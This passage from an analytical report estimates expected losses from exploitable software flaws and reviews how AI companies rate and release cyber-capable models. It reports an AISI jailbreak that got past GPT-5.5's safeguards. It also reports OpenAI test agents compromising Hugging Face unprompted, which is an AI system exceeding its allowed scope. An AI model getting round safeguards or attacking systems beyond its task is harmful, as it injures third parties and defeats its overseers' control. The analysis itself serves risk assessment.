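The 18 days before the release account for more than 70% of the exposure. If weekly releases cut that wait to three days, the loss from a campaign would fall from $30 million to $12 million. Persuading users to restart their browsers sooner would save less, because the exposure after the release totals only about seven days.

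Multiplying 200 million copies by $1,000 gives $200 billion, by far the largest capability-only figure of the three:

| | Remote-access appliance (day 1) | Industrial controller | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only (systems found × L) | $10 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| Loss if a campaign occurs | $690 million | $1.9 billion | $30 million |
| Expected loss | $34 million | $95 million | $1.5 million |
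| Expected loss per reachable system | $290 | $47,500 | less than 1 cent |

The browser flaw ranks first and the appliance flaw last on the capability-only figures, but in expected loss the controller flaw ranks first and the browser flaw last. The expected-loss ranking depends on the invented inputs, particularly the browser's daily rate and the disasters assumed in the controller's L. If attackers could put their exploit on a few of the most visited websites, the daily rate might be a thousand times higher, and the browser flaw would be the most harmful of the three.

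### How uncertain the results are

To turn uncertain inputs into an uncertain result, we can give each factor a range instead of a single value. Here the range is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, so a ratio of 4 for c might mean anything from 0.15 to 0.6. Each factor has a lognormal distribution. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, and so do the squares of the logarithms of the ratios:

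(ln R)² = (ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + … + (ln R₆)²

The ratios below are for the remote-access appliance. They are judgements, based on measurements where these exist.

| Factor | Ratio of 95th to 5th percentile | (ln ratio)² | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| c | 4 | 1.9 | 6% |
| u | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| q | 30 | 11.6 | 37% |
| s | 10 | 5.3 | 17% |
| L | 30 | 11.6 | 37% |
| Expected loss | about 260 | 31.0 | 100% |

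The high estimate is about 260 times the low one, and q and L account for about three quarters of the variance. Knowing N, c and u exactly would reduce this factor only to about 210, so better scans would do little to narrow the estimate. Reducing the ratio for q alone from 30 to 10 would lower the factor to about 145.

They would help more with a flaw whose required settings nobody has surveyed, as was true of Ni8mare at first. If c could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.6, the result would span a factor of about 2,600, and c would contribute more than half of the variance. A survey of a few hundred configurations could remove most of that uncertainty in days, while data on q and L take years to collect.

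Murray and colleagues found a more even pattern in the SaferAI models, where all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. But those models split the risk into different factors, and their ranges come from experts' opinions.

Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring write in a NASA guide, *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles often give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If that is true of the guess for s, the real ratio of its 95th percentile to its 5th is about 270 instead of 10. Most of the extra width would have to be at the low end, because s can't exceed 1.

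The same guide warns against being vague about what a single "best estimate" means. In a lognormal distribution the mean is higher than the median, and the gap grows with the uncertainty. With a ratio of 260, the mean is 4.2 times the median.

| If the day-1 inputs are | Median | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | $8 million | $34 million | $0.5 million to $130 million |
| Medians | $34 million | $144 million | $2 million to $560 million |

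When an analyst fills in a typical value for each factor, those values are medians, and multiplying them gives a quarter of the expected loss. Britton and colleagues recommend treating a single estimate as the median unless there is a good reason not to. The $100,000 for L is an exception because it was calculated as an average.

A lognormal distribution is also a poor fit for u on day 1, when the share is close to 1, because it has no upper limit and would allow u to exceed 1. Replacing it with a range of 0.9 to 1 leaves the overall factor at about 260, because u contributes so little.

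These ranges describe uncertainty about the expected loss. The actual loss also varies because a campaign either happens or doesn't. Lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguish irreducible random variation from reducible gaps in knowledge. Even if researchers knew that q was exactly 0.05, there would be a 95% chance of no loss from a campaign and a 5% chance of a loss in the hundreds of millions.

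### When the factors depend on each other

The 260-fold range assumes that the six factors are independent, so a high value of one is often offset by a low value of another. If all six were always high or low together, their ratios would multiply and the result would span a 108,000-fold range.

Real factors fall somewhere in between. For two that are correlated, the sum of squares gains an extra term:

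2 × ρ × ln R₁ × ln R₂

where ρ is the correlation between their logarithms, from −1 to 1. An exploit that works every time should attract more attackers and also get into more systems, so q and s probably rise together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the span doubles to about 510. The mean rises as well, by 44%, which takes the day-1 expected loss from $34 million to about $49 million.

Other pairs may work in the opposite direction. Attackers who want to stay hidden might choose flaws in products that only large companies use, where each compromise is costly but a mass campaign is unlikely. A correlation of −0.5 between q and L would cut the span to about 80 and the expected loss to $20 million. If attackers instead favour flaws that lead to rich victims, a correlation of +0.5 would raise the span to about 680 and the expected loss to $59 million. Too few campaigns are well documented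 to say which is closer to the truth, so an estimate should show both results.

SaferAI's simulation keeps some of this dependence by using one expert per run, but it misses any links the experts overlooked between the factors.

### From one flaw to a year's supply

Multiplying the number of exploited flaws by the loss from one campaign overstates the annual harm, because most exploited flaws, such as those in small WordPress add-ons, are far less harmful than the one in the example. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 990 a year. At $690 million each, they would cost $680 billion, more than a hundred times Weiss's estimate of annual insured cyber losses. Uninsured losses can't plausibly account for the difference.

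A better method is to sort flaws into groups with similar exposure and estimate each group separately. Suppose that 40 flaws like the one in the remote-access appliance appear each year. If q is 0.05, they would lead to an average of two campaigns a year, although about 13% of years would have none (0.95^40).

The annual estimate also needs a typical value of u, since exploits don't all arrive on the same day. VulnCheck sorts its 495 flaws by the time between publication and the first evidence of an attack. Combining those counts with the appliance's patching curve gives a rough average:

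| First evidence of an attack | Flaws | Approximate u |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 116 | 1 |
| 1–31 days later | 75 | 0.55 |
| 32–365 days later | 156 | 0.11 |
| More than a year later | 148 | 0.10 |
| All | 495 | 0.38 |

With u at 0.38, the average campaign costs about $275 million, and two a year cost $550 million.

If AI made exploits available on day 1 for every flaw that attackers currently begin to use within a year, the average u would rise to 0.71 and the loss per campaign would increase by 86%. This is much less than the threefold increase from moving a single exploit from day 30 to day 1, because attackers already use nearly a quarter of these flaws by the day of publication, and the change doesn't affect the oldest flaws. The assumption is still generous about how much AI would speed up attacks, because some delays have nothing to do with writing exploits. Attackers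 may not have needed the flaw earlier, or nobody may have noticed the first attacks.

AI also increases the supply of flaws. Additions to CISA's list grew by 37% while CVEs doubled. If campaigns against these appliances also grow by 37%, there will be 2.74 a year instead of 2, and the annual loss will be about $1.4 billion. The increase of about $850 million is the uplift from AI in this example. If campaigns instead doubled along with the number of flaws, the annual loss would be about $2 billion and the uplift nearly $1.5 billion.

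Both totals are slightly too high because they count some appliances more than once, when successive campaigns compromise the same ones. If the break-ins were independent, two day-1 campaigns against the same 36,000 appliances would compromise about 12,500 different ones, 10% fewer than adding the two counts gives. The overlap would be larger if the same careless owners fell victim each time.

Adding up many flaws averages out only the errors that are independent from one flaw to the next. An analyst who misjudges how often attackers launch campaigns, or what a compromise costs, will make the same mistake for every flaw. If the errors in all six factors were independent, the annual estimate for 40 flaws would span a factor of only about 7. If the errors in q and L are shared and the rest are independent, it spans a factor of about 130, and adding more flaws could never bring it much below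 120.

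## Using and checking the estimates

AI companies now delay or restrict some models, mostly citing the models' capabilities in hacking tests. By contrast, CISA ordered US agencies in June 2026 to use exposure data when deciding which patches to install first.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find zero-days of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

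On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

The rating is based on benchmarks and expert assessments. In one assessment, Astra had to break into a widely used browser while OpenAI's experts supervised but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a chain of exploits that worked on a version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Adapting the exploits to the official release took another 12 hours. In a second assessment, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so whether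 Astra can break into "many" such systems is partly a matter of judgement.

OpenAI mentions no counts of exposed systems or patching rates among these inputs. Exposure does enter in a loose way, because the company chose widely used software for the tests and designed its safeguards around three large-scale disasters:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
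- a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

The system card only summarises a longer internal report on safeguards, so OpenAI may have used exposure figures there.

OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's hacking abilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. An estimate of harm from the public version should therefore start with a completion rate near 2.4%, then allow for attackers who get around the safeguards.

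In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, "High", one level below Astra's rating. Eight weeks later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, reached "Critical", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Anthropic's restricted release

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, says Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to reduce the risks of broad access. It discusses the model's test results but mentions no figures on exposure or patching as a basis for the decision, so it is unclear whether Anthropic considered any.

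The choice of partners took some account of exposure, since they included the makers of major operating systems. But when IAPS wrote, the programme appeared to leave out large makers of industrial equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. In a survey of 150 industrial organisations cited by IAPS, only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half reported a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. These figures are a reason to give equipment makers early access, because their customers need the most time to install a fix.

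In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Any difference in expected loss between the two versions comes from the safeguards and the users, so a capability score for the underlying model can't measure it.

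### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI tests models but doesn't decide whether companies release them. AISI concludes from Zero Energy that two models can compromise a better-secured network without human help, but it warns that this finding doesn't cover models with their safeguards on.

Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. This advice makes sense even without national exposure figures, because each organisation can inspect its own systems. The British government is also trying out frontier models in its cyber defence, according to the government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

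### Should exposure data change a model's rating?

Exposure data shows which measures would prevent the most loss. In the worked estimates, shortening the wait for a browser update from 18 days to 3 cut the loss a campaign caused from $30 million to $12 million. Slowing down attackers would barely have helped the industrial controllers, since nearly all of them were unpatched. A Critical rating doesn't distinguish between these cases.

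Exposure data would also make claims easier to test. The label "critical" describes what a model can do in a laboratory, so a year with few attacks can't disprove it, whereas a forecast that attackers will compromise 95 sites can be compared with the number they actually compromise.

The data could also justify a stricter rating. OpenAI's definition concerns well-defended targets, but attackers can often choose easier ones. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites figures showing that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware. Suppose that a model rated High can break into 2% of a million poorly protected systems, causing a loss of $5,000 at each, or $100 million in total. A model rated Critical that breaks into half of 100 hardened systems, causing a loss of $1 million at each, does $50 million of harm.

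One objection is that exposure can change within days, while safeguards take weeks to build. OpenAI took 27 days to go from its first warning about Astra to the release. In that time, on the patching curve for the remote-access appliance, the unpatched share would fall from 100% to 34%, and the next flaw would return it to 100%. But a rating could use typical exposure across many flaws, which is more stable. In the Qualys data, the share of known exploited vulnerabilities still open after a week stayed between 58% and 63% for four years.

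Attackers also choose their targets, so an average can be misleading. Suppose a model can exploit ten flaws, nine of which would lead to losses of $1 million each and the tenth to $100 million. The average is $10.9 million, but an attacker who picks the most damaging flaw causes about nine times that. An estimate can use the worst case instead of the average, but only if somebody has measured the exposure of the product with that flaw, and nobody has measured exposure for most software.

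A more serious objection is that a developer could use a low estimate to justify a release that nobody can undo. A company can suspend accounts on its own service, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The estimate for the remote-access appliance had a median of $8 million and a 260-fold range, which leaves about a 7% chance that the true expected loss is above $100 million. A developer that wants to release a model can also choose inputs that lower the estimate. Lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 and s from 0.2 to 0.04 would cut the expected loss from $34 million to $1.4 million, and no published measurement of s could show that 0.04 is wrong. Outside reviewers could set the inputs instead, but they would also have to guess.

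Finally, a detailed map of weak systems would help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products that Astra broke into because some copies may still be unpatched. But a rating needs only totals, and an organisation can keep the addresses private, as Shadowserver does. Even a total can help attackers if it reveals that most copies of a named product are unpatched, so some figures should stay private until owners have had time to respond.

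A compromise is to keep the capability thresholds and use loss estimates to decide when to release models and where to focus patching. The table below shows how much delaying a model's release would help if the model can exploit a newly patched flaw.

| Share still unpatched | Remote-access appliance (half-life 14 days) | Slowly patched network device (half-life 231 days) |
|---|---|---|
| When the patch comes out | 100% | 100% |
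| After 30 days | 30% | 92% |
| After 60 days | 15% | 85% |

For the appliance, waiting a month removes most of the exposure, and waiting a second month removes much less. For the network device, even a two-month wait would remove little, so helping owners install the patch or take the device off the internet would be better.

Under this compromise, an estimate could lengthen a delay or add a safeguard, but it could not lower a rating. That seems the right use for numbers this uncertain. An error would then cause some delay or inconvenience, and a developer would gain nothing by choosing low inputs. However, some harmless releases would be delayed longer than necessary, including releases that defenders could have used.

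### How to record a forecast

A useful forecast gives a number with a range, the indicator that will settle it, and the date on which somebody will check. It should also give any conditions. With 200,000 CVEs in a year, VulnCheck would add about 2,800 exploited flaws if the share stayed constant, or about 990 if the number did. A forecaster could write:

"If 200,000 CVEs appear in 2027, VulnCheck will add between 1,000 and 2,000 exploited flaws by 31 December (80% confidence)."

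If only 150,000 CVEs appear, the constant-share prediction falls to 2,100. Without the condition on the number of CVEs, a drop caused by fewer disclosures could be mistaken for restraint by attackers.

The indicator also has to measure the same thing throughout. VulnCheck's count can rise because more organisations report attacks to it, even if attackers do nothing new. Checking CISA's list as well would help reveal this.

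The choice of indicator matters a lot when measuring the time from disclosure to attack. IAPS cites Zero Day Clock figures showing that the average fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. A forecast that "the time to exploitation will fall below a day" would already be true by the first measure and far from true by the second. IAPS also describes the Zero Day Clock figures as the time to a "working exploit" in one place and to "confirmed exploitation" in another.

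The average time from disclosure to attack can also be too low for recent flaws, because the slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers use half of a group of flaws one day after disclosure and the other half at an even pace over two years. The true average is 183 days, but someone who checks after 100 days sees only the early attacks and gets an average of about 7 days. If Zero Day Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, this effect explains some of the fall in its figures.

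For rare events, the record should also specify in advance which results would be surprising. The annual estimate for remote-access appliances is two campaigns on average, with a 13% chance of none, so one year with none would be weak evidence against the estimate. The chance of six or more is only 1.4%, so seeing that many would be a good reason to raise q.

A probability forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A single score depends heavily on luck, so forecasters should be compared by their average scores over many forecasts.

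Forecasters can also commit to a claim without revealing it. Wiblin says in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Anthropic published hashes of vulnerabilities it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check that it matches the earlier hash. A researcher could use the same method to commit to a detailed exposure estimate without giving attackers a list of targets.

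### Forecasts made since April 2026

Few public claims made after the announcement of Mythos Preview had all these parts. The table compares some of them with the record up to early December.

| Claim | Source | Record since then |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026 | IAPS | An open-weight model matched it on AISI's shorter tasks after four months, earlier than forecast |
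| Adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 | IAPS | Unresolved, since AISI's comparison of open-weight models doesn't settle it |
| Discovery could outrun patching | IAPS | About nine in ten of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch |
| AI mainly makes existing attack methods faster and cheaper | CSIS | CVEs doubled, but additions to CISA's list rose by only 37% |
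| Autonomous AI attacks are "largely aspirational" | CSIS | OpenAI's test agents broke into a real company's systems |

Unlike most forecasters, IAPS gave dates. But it wrote that adversaries "could" reach each level by its date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong whether or not they do. A probability for each level would have made it possible to check the forecast.

CSIS was describing the situation at the time, but its claims implied that little would change soon. Later events have most weakened its claim about autonomous attacks. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that AI agents can break into a real company, but nobody ordered the attack, so it doesn't show that criminals are using agents this way. CSIS also wrote that AI was not producing zero-day exploits "at scale". Google's single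 case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that AI probably helped develop doesn't contradict this.

The July attacks on more than 100 US water systems may be the most harmful recorded campaign of the period. They match the warnings about critical infrastructure, but attackers don't need AI to get into exposed controllers with default passwords. The attacks therefore support the warnings only if investigators find that AI made a difference.

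In April, Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, gave one of the strongest warnings when he called Mythos Preview an AI that could break into "almost any computer on Earth". He has since withdrawn that claim. He now points out that only the best state groups have shown they can break into iPhones remotely, and that a model may find serious flaws but be unable to combine them into a complete attack. The later tests support his correction, since even Astra, a stronger model, failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

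Forecasts of capability, however, have tended to be too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, as Help Net Security reports. By February, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Over a year, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to resist models "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

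### Why the record is weak evidence

The lack of an obvious AI-driven disaster is only weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. Wiblin suggests that safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to change their habits, and most break-ins may still be undetected. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the warnings were sound. Using invented figures, suppose also that the chance of seeing no disaster by now was 90% if the warnings were sound and 98% if they weren't. Seeing no disaster should then lower that person's confidence only to 48%.

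Restricted access to Mythos Preview is one reason why a sound warning might not yet have come true, but the restriction covered only one company's model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that GPT-5.5 performed similarly in AISI's tests and was available to the public. In six hours, AISI developed a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Some attackers may therefore have had access to a model about as good as Mythos Preview, so the fact that the warnings haven't yet come true is slightly stronger evidence for the sceptics.

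Defenders also acted on the warnings. The number of security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, according to Wiblin. If early fixes prevented eight of ten campaigns, the public would see only two. A sceptic who had predicted two would look right, even though ten would have been the correct prediction without the fixes.

AI use is also hard to attribute. CSIS explains that AI can remove the coding and language habits that investigators use to identify attackers. Investigators know that one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records with an AI company.

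Even when investigators know that a group uses AI, they may not know whether AI increased the harm. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. A rise like this could occur because more groups started using AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. For example, if 100 gangs each carry out ten attacks a year and the number that use AI rises from 20 to 38, attacks by AI-using gangs rise by 90%, from 200 to 380, while the total stays at 1,000.

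Total attacks and losses are better indicators because nobody has to identify the attackers' tools. IAPS proposes a US Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect and analyse such data. Researchers could then compare software whose makers had early access to the strongest models with software whose makers didn't. Suppose exploited flaws rise from 100 to 110 in the first group and from 50 to 80 in the second. The faster rise in the second group would suggest that early access helped, or that attackers had moved to easier targets. If attackers had only switched targets, the total would have stayed at 150, but it rises to 190.
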